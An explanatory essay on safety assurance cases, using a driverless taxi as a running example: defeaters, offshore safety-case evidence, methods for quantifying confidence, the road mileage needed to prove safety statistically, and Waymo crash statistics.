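Another reply to Leveson is to make engineers challenge their own argument. A defeater is a specific reason why a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence might be wrong. In eliminative argumentation, a method that John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed, engineers list the defeaters for each part of the argument and try to eliminate them.

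The claim that the taxi recognises people in time has at least three kinds of defeater. One challenges the claim itself, such as "unless the person is wearing a dark coat at dusk". Another challenges the evidence, such as "unless staff labelled the recordings wrongly". A third challenges the inference from the evidence to the claim, such as "unless the recordings contain too little dusk". Engineers can eliminate a defeater by finding evidence against it or by changing the taxi. They record any that remain as doubts, but deciding how much these should lower a numerical level of confidence is a separate problem. Some engineers also write a "countercase", a full argument that the system is unsafe, to see how strong that argument is.

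It is difficult to know which defeaters to look for. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues searched 20 years of research for published safety arguments that included defeaters. Together with their own work on small drones, this gave them six safety arguments from 10 papers. Two researchers independently labelled each defeater, then agreed on seven categories. The examples here apply those categories to the taxi.

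| Category | Possible defeater |
|---|---|
| Logical fallacy | The company argues that the taxi is safe because it has never hit anyone |
| Context | A broken street light makes the crossing darker than expected |
| Evidence validity | The recordings contain too few dusk encounters |
| Requirements | No requirement covers a person who stops halfway across |
| Structure | The camera and lidar share a power supply |
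| Adversarial | Somebody dazzles the camera with a laser |
| Uncertainty | A pedestrian does something nobody has anticipated |

The list works well as a set of prompts. But its "real-world" defeaters came from six published safety arguments, and the label doesn't mean that they caused accidents. Six arguments are also too few to show which categories matter most. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that engineers might stop thinking once they reach the end of the list. They tried the taxonomy on their own drone case and left tests with other users for later.

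Finding a defeater is of little use if nobody remembers how the team dealt with it. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters, such as recording who raised the objection, what it assumes and what risk remains after the fix. They turned the criteria into a one-page form and filled it in for a drone and a molecular program that computes with DNA. They published 12 more cards covering seven systems.

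The drone card challenges the claim that the drone reliably detects other aircraft. The safety argument relied on combining several sensors to make detection more reliable. But when the sensors were badly calibrated, combining them amplified their shared errors, and the drone kept switching between avoiding an object and ignoring it. It took evasive action late in two of eight test flights. The card lists a partial fix, which some drones can't use, and leaves the defeater open.

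That is much more useful to a reviewer than "unless the sensors fail". It also makes weak reasoning in the card itself easy to spot and question. According to the card, the delays violated a two-second limit because they exceeded 1.5 seconds, but there is no explanation of how a 1.5-second delay breaks that limit.

The study shows that people can fill in the cards for very different systems, but it didn't test whether using the cards helps them find more flaws. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a company lists many minor objections, answers them all, and leaves out the serious ones. The taxi company could fill 200 cards with problems like loose cables and dirty lenses without mentioning dusk. The search for defeaters therefore works best when some of the people searching gain nothing from the taxi's approval.

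### Do assurance cases make anything safer?

The most detailed evidence here comes from offshore oil, where HSE evaluated the new regime after about two years. It examined 13 installations whose safety cases contained enough data to compare estimated risk before and after planned improvements. The expected number of deaths across all 13 fell by about 70%, from 4 a year to 1.19. Three older platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction.

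These were predictions from the companies' own safety cases, not counts of deaths, and they included improvements the companies had yet to make. HSE was also judging its own regime, though it cautioned that the regulations were probably not the only cause, since the industry had been making changes since Piper Alpha. Only nine of the 21 companies surveyed said the regulations had directly influenced their systems for managing safety. Most of the others mainly credited Cullen's report.

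HSE also surveyed 1,102 offshore workers, and 72% said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. But almost a quarter wrongly believed that safety cases were instructions from HSE to make improvements, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence that the cases worked.

The evidence that outside review finds flaws is stronger. By March 1995, HSE's assessors had raised 13 problems that companies had to resolve before HSE would accept their cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. Companies responded with new equipment, more rigorous risk assessments and better fire protection for escape routes. This shows that expert reviewers who can reject a case can get real changes made. But nobody compared them with equally skilled inspectors working from a checklist, so we don't know whether they needed a structured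 argument to find the problems. By the end of 1995, the regime had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion, money that could have paid for many inspectors instead.

Comparisons between industries don't settle the matter either. Leveson pointed out that some industries with safety cases, including offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* calls this a "bold statement". Offshore drilling was dangerous before it had safety cases, and regulators often introduce safety cases because an industry is dangerous. A fair test would compare similar installations with and without them.

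*LLMs as Judges* (2025) notes that reviewers usually know much less about the system than its developers do, and may have to search the documents for the argument. Some end up commenting mainly on the presentation. A clear diagram should make the argument easier to find, but it could also make a weak argument look more convincing. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

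Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, although all three work at York, helped to write SACE and have reason to favour the method. They found that the main study of whether assurance cases work, published by NASA in 2017, relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners. Better evidence is hard to get because companies rarely share their safety cases, serious accidents are rare, and no company wants to pay for the same safety work twice so that researchers can compare the results. They add that other safety methods mostly lack such evidence too, so its absence is not a reason to prefer another method.

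One proposed study would compare safety cases with other methods on two aircraft systems and track software-related safety incidents over five years. The first system is conventional wheel-braking software on an aircraft with a pilot, where the study's proposers think a clearer argument might make very little difference. The second is software that taxis an unmanned aircraft by itself, where they think a clearer argument might reduce the number of incidents. They doubt that industry would pay for the study.

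## How much confidence can an assurance case justify?

A safety case can have a clear structure and an answer to every known defeater and still leave a careful reader only 90% sure that its main claim is true. Whether 90% is enough depends on what the consequences would be if the claim were false, and on where the figure came from.

### Integrity levels and confidence levels

Suppose the taxi has a backup brake that must stop it when the main brakes fail. The brake's integrity level, such as SIL 3, determines how rigorously engineers must develop it. For a function that seldom has to act, SIL 3 also sets a target of 1 to 10 failures per 10,000 demands, where a demand is a time when the brake is needed.

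A statistical confidence level describes a procedure for drawing conclusions from data. If a brake works on all 3,000 randomly chosen test demands, a statistician can say "at the 95% confidence level" that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000, because a brake that failed more often would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. This doesn't mean the brake is 95% likely to meet that limit. If 99 of every 100 brakes from the supplier failed on slightly more than 1 demand in 1,000, about five of those 99 would pass the test, along with at most one good brake.

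Confidence in an argument is how strongly we are justified in believing its claim, allowing for everything that might be wrong. Engineers who developed a brake to SIL 3 and tested it at the 95% confidence level could reasonably be only 80% confident in it if they suspect that their test rig never got it as hot or as wet as a real street would.

Standards don't always distinguish between how often a system fails and how sure people are of that judgement. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, observe that people use SILs to express both. IEC 61508 asks for at least 70% confidence in data on hardware failure rates, but they found that its part on software didn't mention confidence.

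### Why a small doubt can outweigh the claim

Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that the backup brake fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, and will say nothing more. Bloomfield and colleagues worked out the highest chance of failure on the next demand that fits such a statement. Let *y* be the claimed limit and *x* the assessor's doubt. In the worst case, the brake fails with probability *y* if the claim is true and fails every time if the claim is false. The overall chance of failure is then

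(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

With *x* = 0.01 and *y* = 0.001, this gives 0.01 + 0.001 − 0.00001, or about 1.1%, which is 11 times the claimed limit. To see why, imagine 100 brakes, of which 99 fail once in 1,000 demands and one never works. If each faces 1,000 demands, the 99 good brakes fail 99 times in total and the broken one fails 1,000 times. Making the good brakes more reliable would hardly change the total.

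To support an overall figure of 1 in 1,000, the assessor has to make a stronger claim and also be much surer of it.

| Claimed failure probability | Confidence needed for an overall 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| At most 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| At most 1 in 2,000 | 99.95% |
| At most 1 in 10,000 | 99.91% |
| Zero | 99.9% |

Even an assessor who claims that the brake is perfect needs 99.9% confidence in that claim. An overall figure of 1 in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

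The worst case is deliberately harsh, since somebody would probably notice a brake that never works. If the assessor could show that the claim is wrong by at most a factor of 100, the overall chance of failure would drop from 1.1% to about 0.2%. But that limit would need its own argument, and Bloomfield and colleagues warn that such limits are harder to defend.

Doubt still matters under milder assumptions. In one model, an assessor thinks the most likely failure probability is 0.003, in the middle of the SIL 2 band, but allows that it could be much higher. If the assessor is only about 67% confident that the system meets SIL 2, the average failure probability is 0.01, where SIL 1 begins. Twelve experts also judged a real safety function. Three doubted it and gave it a very high failure rate. The main group was about 90% confident that it met SIL 2, yet their answers also implied an average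 of 0.01.

One way to account for doubts about a system is to make a weaker claim about its safety. Assessors of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England weakened the claim for its protection software by a factor of ten because they had doubts about how it was developed. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a larger reduction, of at least two SILs, when a claim rests mainly on having followed a process. That would severely weaken claims for automotive software, because ISO 26262 relies heavily on process.

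The other remedy is to look for evidence that rules out the worst possibilities, since they contribute most of the risk. A British nuclear study group proposed a companion to ALARP called ACARP, under which a company must be "as confident as reasonably practicable" in its claims. Nobody had adopted it by 2007. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues later took up the same problem in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. They expect expert judgement to remain important because certainty is rarely available.

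### Assurance 2.0

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby proposed a stricter way to build and judge assurance cases in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and developed it in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022). They had seen ordinary assurance cases work well for traditional systems but poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning. Their standard is "indefeasibility", which an argument meets if no credible new information would change its conclusion.

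Engineers first make each step of the argument logically valid, using side claims to state any conditions it depends on. They then weigh the evidence, separating what they measured from what they want to conclude. For the taxi, the measured claim might be that the software recognised people too late in 10 of a million recordings. The useful claim is that it will be too late in at most one of 50,000 street encounters, and the dusk error lies in the step from the measured claim to this one.

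Engineers can use a confirmation measure to check how much a piece of evidence adds to their confidence in a claim. A simple one is their confidence after seeing the evidence minus their confidence before. Another compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

Suppose engineers are 90% confident that a pedestrian detector is good, and they then run a track test that good detectors pass 99% of the time. If bad detectors pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises the engineers' confidence only to 91%. If bad detectors pass it 5% of the time, a pass raises it to 99%. The 91% is high almost entirely because the engineers were already confident before the test.

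Next, engineers and outside reviewers look for defeaters. While a defeater remains open, the claim it casts doubt on and every claim above it count as unsupported. Engineers may accept a residual doubt if the risk is small enough, both from that doubt alone and from all similar doubts together. For example, ten unresolved warnings from a code analysis tool might be acceptable when 100 would not be. However, Barrett, Fox and colleagues point out in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) that the method doesn't explain how to assess that risk.

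Engineers or other experts quantify their confidence in an argument only after it has passed these checks. They estimate how likely each claim at the bottom is to be true, then combine the estimates step by step up to the main claim. The right way to combine them depends on how the claims are related. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) applies several formulas to the same three claims, held with 90%, 85% and 80% confidence.

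| Relationship between the three claims | Calculation | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| All needed, and the doubts never overlap | 100% minus the sum of the doubts | 55% |
| All needed, and independent | Multiply the confidences | 61.2% |
| Each covers an equal, separate share of the risk | Average | 85% |
| One already covers everything the others do | Take the highest | 90% |
| Independent checks of the same thing | 100% minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

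Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the first two formulas, which were the original ones, for general use because they give very low confidence in the main claim of any large argument, almost regardless of its content. With the newer formulas, the engineer must choose the right relationship. In this example, that choice can change the answer from 55% to 99.7%, far more than any plausible adjustment to the three estimates would.

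### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts in which arrows show which facts influence which. Each fact has a table of probabilities that depend on the facts pointing to it. When an engineer enters an observation, such as a passed test, software uses Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the other facts.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend these networks for steps with complex dependencies, such as software testing. A mistake in the specification can mislead both the programmers and the people who decide what counts as a correct test result, so faulty software may pass its tests. Simply combining confidences ignores this dependence, which a network can represent.

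Their example also shows how hard such calculations are to check. The inputs they print imply that faulty software has about a 14% chance of passing its tests, but they report 33%. That can't be right, because their table never gives faulty software more than a 30% chance. They say the inputs were "plucked from the air" and that the relationships between the quantities matter more than the values, but an assessor approving a system would need the values to be right too.

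The two methods can disagree, for example about the claim that the taxi recognises people in time. Recorded encounters leave a 5% doubt about this claim, and track tests leave 10%. If the two checks are independent, Assurance 2.0 multiplies the doubts to get 0.5%, so confidence in the claim is 99.5%.

Now suppose that the recordings and the track tests use the same definition of "in time", and the engineers see a 4% chance that this definition is too lenient. If it is, both kinds of evidence are misleading. In a Bayesian network, the definition has its own place in the diagram, with arrows to both. The 4% is already part of the doubt about each kind of evidence, which leaves 1% and 6% for problems that affect only one of them.

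| Method | Calculation of the doubt | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance 2.0, independent checks | 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 | 99.5% |
| Bayesian network, shared definition | 0.04 + 0.96 × (0.01/0.96) × (0.06/0.96) ≈ 0.041 | 95.9% |

The network leaves eight times as much doubt. But Assurance 2.0 can also account for the shared definition, in the side claim that the checks are independent. If the engineers are 96% confident in that claim, they multiply 99.5% by 96% and get 95.5%, close to the network's answer. The large difference in the table comes from overlooking the shared definition, and engineers who overlooked it would leave it out of the network too.

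### Dempster–Shafer theory

An assessor who says a claim is 50% likely might have strong evidence on both sides or no evidence at all. Dempster–Shafer theory distinguishes these cases by letting the assessor leave some weight uncommitted. If the assessor uses track tests to assign 60% of the weight to the claim and 20% against it, leaving 20% uncommitted, belief in the claim is 60%. Its plausibility, which is all the weight not assigned against it, is 80%.

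The theory's original rule for combining sources multiplies their weights, discards the part where they contradict each other, and scales up the rest to make 100%. Suppose the recorded encounters give 90% for the claim, nothing against it and 10% uncommitted. When they are combined with the track tests, 18% of the total weight is contradictory. After the rule discards that 18%, belief in the claim is 95%, higher than either source gave, even though the track tests found evidence against it.

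An engineer should want to know why the track tests went badly before calculating anything. Researchers have proposed many alternative rules, which Bloomfield and Rushby take as a sign that the details are unsettled. They also object that these methods are meant to check an argument's logic, deal with objections to it and measure its strength all at once.

### Subjective logic and updates during operation

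Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, also separates belief, disbelief and uncertainty, and provides rules for calculating them from counts. Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, use it to keep a safety case current while a vehicle drives. With *r* observations for a claim and *s* against it, the formulas are

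belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

Herd and colleagues use the example of a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. In tests it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. If it had found 22 and missed one, the detection rate would have been about the same, but the uncertainty would have been 0.08. They then add uncertainty by hand because the test images may not be representative.

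The claim about the detector has a safety performance indicator, the kind of monitored threshold that UL 4600 describes. A video frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. After every 10 frames, the method forms a new opinion from the violations and combines it with the existing one.

Simply adding the new counts would make the method slow to react. Five violations in 10 frames would lower a belief of 0.956 only to 0.954, because thousands of earlier observations outweigh them. Herd and colleagues therefore add a penalty that moves belief to disbelief as soon as violations appear. In their simulations, belief fell sharply after the detector missed several cones, probably because some cones hid others, and then recovered slowly. On a short night-time drive, too little evidence left some uncertainty.

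This could be a good alarm for a fleet operator, who could restrict the taxis when disbelief passes a limit. An auditor could later see which claim had weakened and how the operator responded. But the penalty departs from the ordinary rules of probability by design, so the result is no longer the probability that the claim is true.

Finding 95.7% of cones doesn't automatically justify 95.7% confidence that a detector is good enough. If the requirement were 99%, the tests would show that the detector almost certainly fails it, but the formula would still give a starting belief of 0.956. The method also relied on a simulator that knew where every cone was, information a real taxi doesn't have.

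### Can anyone check the numbers?

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA tested 12 methods for quantifying confidence by reworking their inventors' published examples and then changing the inputs. Bloomfield and Rushby describe several of the resulting counterexamples and reply to them.

In one example, an argument has 20 subclaims, 19 with high confidence and one with very low confidence, yet many methods still give high confidence in the conclusion. If the subclaims were 20 equally important hazards, with 95% confidence that the taxi handles each of the first 19 and 5% for the last, the average would be 90.5%. Bloomfield and Rushby answer that Assurance 2.0 would never reach the confidence calculation, because nobody could accept the weak subclaim as true in the logical check that comes first.

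That reply deals with a subclaim at 5% but works less well for one at 70%, which an assessor might accept. If the other 19 subclaims were at 99%, the average would be 97.6%. Bloomfield and Rushby say that the numbers help the assessor notice the weak subclaim. They do if the assessor looks at all 20 figures and not just the overall figure.

Another counterexample shows that average confidence can depend on how engineers divide an argument. Two subclaims with 95% and 50% confidence average 72.5%. If someone splits the stronger one into ten parts and gives each 95%, the average rises to 90.9% with no new evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this contrived, because a tenth of a test campaign should justify less confidence than the whole campaign. Their objection is reasonable, but it relies on assessors to lower their figures by the right amount.

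In one example, Graydon and Holloway took an argument that a system is safe because engineers have eliminated every hazard on a list, and varied the confidence that the list was complete.

| Confidence that the list is complete | Confidence in safety, original method | Confidence in safety, Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.01% | 86.4% | 0.009% |

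The original method's result barely changes even when the list is almost certainly incomplete. Assurance 2.0 multiplies by the confidence in the list, which gives much more sensible results. Under Assurance 2.0, the last argument would fail on logical grounds whatever the confidence figure.

These replies show that the newer formulas avoid some absurd results, but not that claims given 90% confidence turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Graydon and Holloway found that inventors usually illustrated their methods with examples rather than testing them with experiments or historical records. They concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone uses them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 report adds better formulas and more examples, but no such validation.

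### A trial on frontier AI

Barrett and colleagues, working with the British organisation Arcadia Impact, tried Assurance 2.0 on a safety case for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The case is an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of helping people carry out cyberattacks. They examined one small part of it, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days.

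This part has seven elements: three subclaims about detecting the attack, updating the safety case and shutting down the model, a side claim for each, and a side claim that the three stages follow one another without delay. The team gave the elements invented confidences of between 60% and 90%. Multiplying these gave about 17% confidence in the seven-day claim, while adding up the doubts gave zero confidence. For the claim to reach 95%, each element would need about 99.3%.

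Overall confidence is harder to justify in larger arguments. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, mention an industrial case with about 500 elements. If all of them had to be true and were independent, 95% confidence in the whole argument would require 99.99% confidence in each element. With 99% confidence in each, confidence in the whole would be under 1%. This calculation overstates the problem because real arguments also contain elements that support each other. Still, few experts could defend a figure like 99.99% for a judgement about people or future events.

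The team found it more useful to compare doubts. One was that new attacks often go unnoticed for weeks, and another was that managers might resist a shutdown. Settling the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, while settling the second would raise it only to 20%. The first doubt also seemed more likely to be justified and easier to investigate, so the team should address it first however it weighs those factors.

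Barrett and colleagues also tried using language models instead of a panel of experts to estimate the probabilities. They argue that this makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but a panel of models can give the same wrong answer every time. According to Rushby, Arcadia Impact has since used Assurance 2.0 to structure an outside review of Google DeepMind's work on dangerous capabilities in language models.

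### What practitioners do instead

Barrett and colleagues cite a study in which Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 people with experience of real assurance cases. Thirteen had a negative view of quantitative methods, one had a positive view, and the other five had no opinion or gave unclear answers. Only two of the 19 had used such a method on a real system.

Some said that a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number, because managers and regulators are used to trusting numbers in engineering. One imagined telling a regulator that they were 86% confident a system wouldn't hurt anyone, and then having to prove the 86%. Ten said the results were hard to interpret. Diemert and colleagues give the example of a result of 0.82, from which nobody can tell whether the system is ready to deploy, or whether 0.87 would be enough. The work involved also put people off. One Dempster–Shafer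 method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, so a case with 500 elements would need at least 1,500.

All 19 relied on review by colleagues or independent experts, 12 used defeaters, and nine used checklists. One interviewee's company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When the company first searched for defeaters, it found about 25 problems it had missed, and around 12 had no easy fix. The interviewee with a positive view of numbers had used Bayesian methods and found that experts judged better when they had an initial estimate to react to, even an arbitrary one.

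The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, and most of the critics had never used the methods on a real system. Their answers explain why the methods are rare but are weak evidence about whether the numbers are accurate.

### What a confidence number can support

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the numbers to compare arguments, to see where more work would help most, and to decide how much assurance a less dangerous system needs. These uses are easier to justify than an absolute claim, because an error that affects two numbers in the same way may not change which is higher.

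An assessor comparing two arguments can still choose the weaker one by misjudging how their subclaims are related. Suppose one argument has two subclaims at 90%, and another has one at 99% and one at 80%. If both subclaims have to be true, multiplying gives 81% for the first argument and 79% for the second. If they are independent checks of the same thing, the first gets 99% and the second 99.8%. A comparison is worth repeating with other formulas and inputs, and worth trusting only if the order stays the same.

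For an absolute claim about risk, an assessor also needs to know how bad things would be if the argument were wrong. Suppose the taxi recognises people too late in one of 50,000 encounters if its safety case is right, and in one of 5,000 if it is wrong. With 90% confidence in the case, the overall rate is

0.9 × 1/50,000 + 0.1 × 1/5,000 = 0.000038

or about one in 26,000. With 80% confidence, it is about one in 18,000. This is useful for exploring possibilities, and it shows that the company could reduce the risk by limiting the harm from a mistaken safety case, for instance by starting with a small fleet. But to present one in 26,000 as the taxi's actual rate, the company would have to justify the 90%.

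Barrett and colleagues compare confidence in a safety case to confidence in a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine have been right 19 times out of 20, people have good reason to be 95% confident in the next one. Safety assessors have no comparable record, because serious accidents are rare and few people go back to check which claims were true. Without such a record, an assessor's "90% confident" is an informed opinion expressed as a number, and a regulator shouldn't treat it as a measurement.

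An absolute figure is easier to defend when the claim is about a failure rate and data from tests or operation support it. For very rare failures, such data are not enough. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, calculate that testing alone would take around 115,000 years to support a rate of one failure in a billion hours. Regulators can still certify airliners because they also know how engineers designed, analysed and checked them.

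## How much can live operation prove?

Nobody can test for 115,000 years, but cars kill people far more often than airliner software fails, and a large fleet of driverless taxis covers millions of miles a week. A company might therefore hope to show from its own record that its cars kill fewer people than human drivers do.

### How many miles without a death?

Suppose that deaths happen independently and at a constant rate of λ per mile. The chance that a fleet drives *n* miles without one is e^(−λ*n*). To claim at confidence level *C* that the true rate is below λ, the fleet needs a record so long that cars with a rate of λ would have had only a 1 − *C* chance of achieving it. Setting e^(−λ*n*) equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

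*n* = −ln(1 − *C*)/λ

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied an equivalent formula to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Because −ln(0.05) is about 3, a fleet must drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below that level. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

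If one death occurs during the test, the test can continue but requires more miles. The chance of at most one death is e^(−λ*n*)(1 + λ*n*), which falls to 5% when λ*n* is about 4.74. The fleet would then need about 435 million miles.

The death rate for human drivers has since risen slightly, which makes it easier for an autonomous system to beat. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a US rate of 1.34 deaths per 100 million miles in 2022, and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014.

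| Deaths during the test | Miles needed at 1.09 per 100 million | Miles needed at 1.34 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 224 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 354 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 470 million |

Less serious harm is much quicker to test. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate of reported injuries, and 1.6 million without a crash would do the same for reported crashes. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on an engineers' mailing list, suggested concentrating on crashes for this reason. He pointed out that seat belts and airbags will still stop many crashes from killing people, whoever is driving. But crash rates can't stand in for death rates, because driverless cars have a substantially different mix of crashes from human drivers.

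### Small improvements need billions of miles

Matching human drivers is a low bar, and a real fleet will have some deaths. Let λ₀ be the human death rate and λ₁ the fleet's true, lower rate. The distance needed to detect the difference is roughly

*n* = λ₁ × ((1.645 + 0.842)/(λ₀ − λ₁))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show it, which would take their hundred cars about 500 years. A fleet 5% safer would have to drive 215 billion miles. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so halving a small improvement roughly quadruples the distance.

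Their conclusion that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" rests on these figures. It is much weaker for a fleet that is far safer than human drivers. A fleet that really was 80% safer would have about an 87% chance of driving 578 million miles with no more than two deaths, which would be enough to pass at the 1.09 rate.

Kalra and Paddock also thought their distances were optimistic, because they treated the human fatality rate as known and fixed. But that rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because of better cars. If a fleet takes years to gather its evidence, the human rate it set out to beat may be out of date by the time it finishes.

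### Software engineers had met this problem before

In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that the failure rates required of aircraft software are too low to measure by testing. Running several separately written versions of a program doesn't solve this problem, because the calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and establishing that independence would take as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

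Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They argued that if all you know about a system is that it has worked without failure for some period, it has only about an even chance of working for as long again. This follows if you start by treating every failure rate as equally plausible. After *n* miles without a death, the chance of another *m* miles without one is then *n*/(*n* + *m*), which is a half when *m* equals *n*.

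A fleet with 275 million death-free miles would therefore have only a 50% chance of driving another 275 million without a death. This is compatible with the 95% confidence in the RAND calculation. A fleet at the limit of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles would average three deaths over the next 275 million, and the clean record is only just long enough to make that rate implausible.

Live operation is a more promising test for cars than for aircraft software. At 25 mph, the death rate from human driving is about 2.7 per 10 million hours, roughly 270 times the aviation target of one failure in a billion hours. That rate is close to the limit of what a large fleet can test.

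### Using prior evidence without assuming too much

A regulator usually knows something about a fleet, such as its design and test results, before the cars drive their first mile in public. Bayesian inference combines this prior evidence with the road record. Its usual form, though, requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible death rate, and hardly anyone could justify that much detail.

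*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao et al., 2019) uses conservative Bayesian inference instead. The assessor states only a prior belief they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below some goal. Infinitely many prior distributions fit such a statement. The method finds the one that leaves the least confidence after the road test and reports that level of confidence.

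Suppose an assessor is 80% confident that a fleet's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate of 1.09, and won't say anything about the other 20%. In the worst case, the 80% sits exactly at a tenth of the human rate, since a safer fleet would be more likely to have a clean record. The 20% sits just above the human rate, where an unsafe fleet has its best chance of looking safe. If θ is the prior confidence, ε the goal and λ the human rate, the confidence that the fleet is no worse than human drivers after *n* death-free miles is at least

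θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−λ*n*))

This cautious approach reaches 95% confidence after about 159 million miles, compared with 275 million under the RAND formula. If the prior evidence is weak and the assessor starts at only 50% confidence, it takes about 300 million miles, more than the RAND formula requires.

Earlier versions of the method were for equipment such as nuclear protection systems and assumed a test with no failures. Zhao and colleagues had to allow for failures because driverless cars crash. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) again compares their results with RAND's.

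A single death can greatly reduce the confidence this approach guarantees. Suppose the assessor who started at 80% also says that no fleet could have less than a hundredth of the human death rate. After 275 million miles without a death, their confidence is at least 98%. With one death, the guaranteed minimum is only 44%, because the worst case now puts the 80% probability at a hundredth of the human rate, and a fleet that good would be very unlikely to have had a death so soon.

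All these calculations assume that miles are independent. We learn little when a taxi that has safely passed a junction a thousand times passes it again in the same light, and a fault that causes one crash may soon cause another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends the conservative method to cases where one outcome may affect the odds of the next.

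### What the crash studies found

Waymo is the only company that publishes enough driverless mileage to calculate crash rates, so nearly all the evidence is about its fleet. Its researchers calculated human crash rates from police records and traffic data for the areas where its taxis drive, and counted every crash regardless of fault.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) is a peer-reviewed study by Waymo covering 56.7 million miles. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark at intersections, 92% fewer involving pedestrians, and 82% fewer each for cyclists and motorcyclists. Crashes with suspected serious injuries were down 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

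The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used insurance claims instead of police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. Compared with newer cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%. All four reductions were statistically significant. The second comparison helps address Koopman and Widen's worry about a "risk subsidy", because it suggests that little of the difference comes from Waymo having newer cars. Liability claims also tend to leave out crashes that were clearly somebody else's fault, so they come closer to measuring the harm Waymo is responsible for.

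Waymo's latest analysis covers 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas through June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which any vehicle's airbag deployed, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths.

These percentages imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human figure were exact, the 95% interval for the reduction would be roughly 79% to 85%, accounting only for chance. For serious injuries, the counts are about 3 and 58, which give a wider interval of about 85% to 99%.

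The improvement varies a lot between types of crash.

| Crashes with an injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles at intersections | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle runs into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes are now rear-end crashes, compared with about a sixth of human drivers' injury crashes. Bishop's suggestion would require scaling down an overall crash rate to predict deaths, but the difference in crash types means we can't simply do that.

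### Have outsiders found the same?

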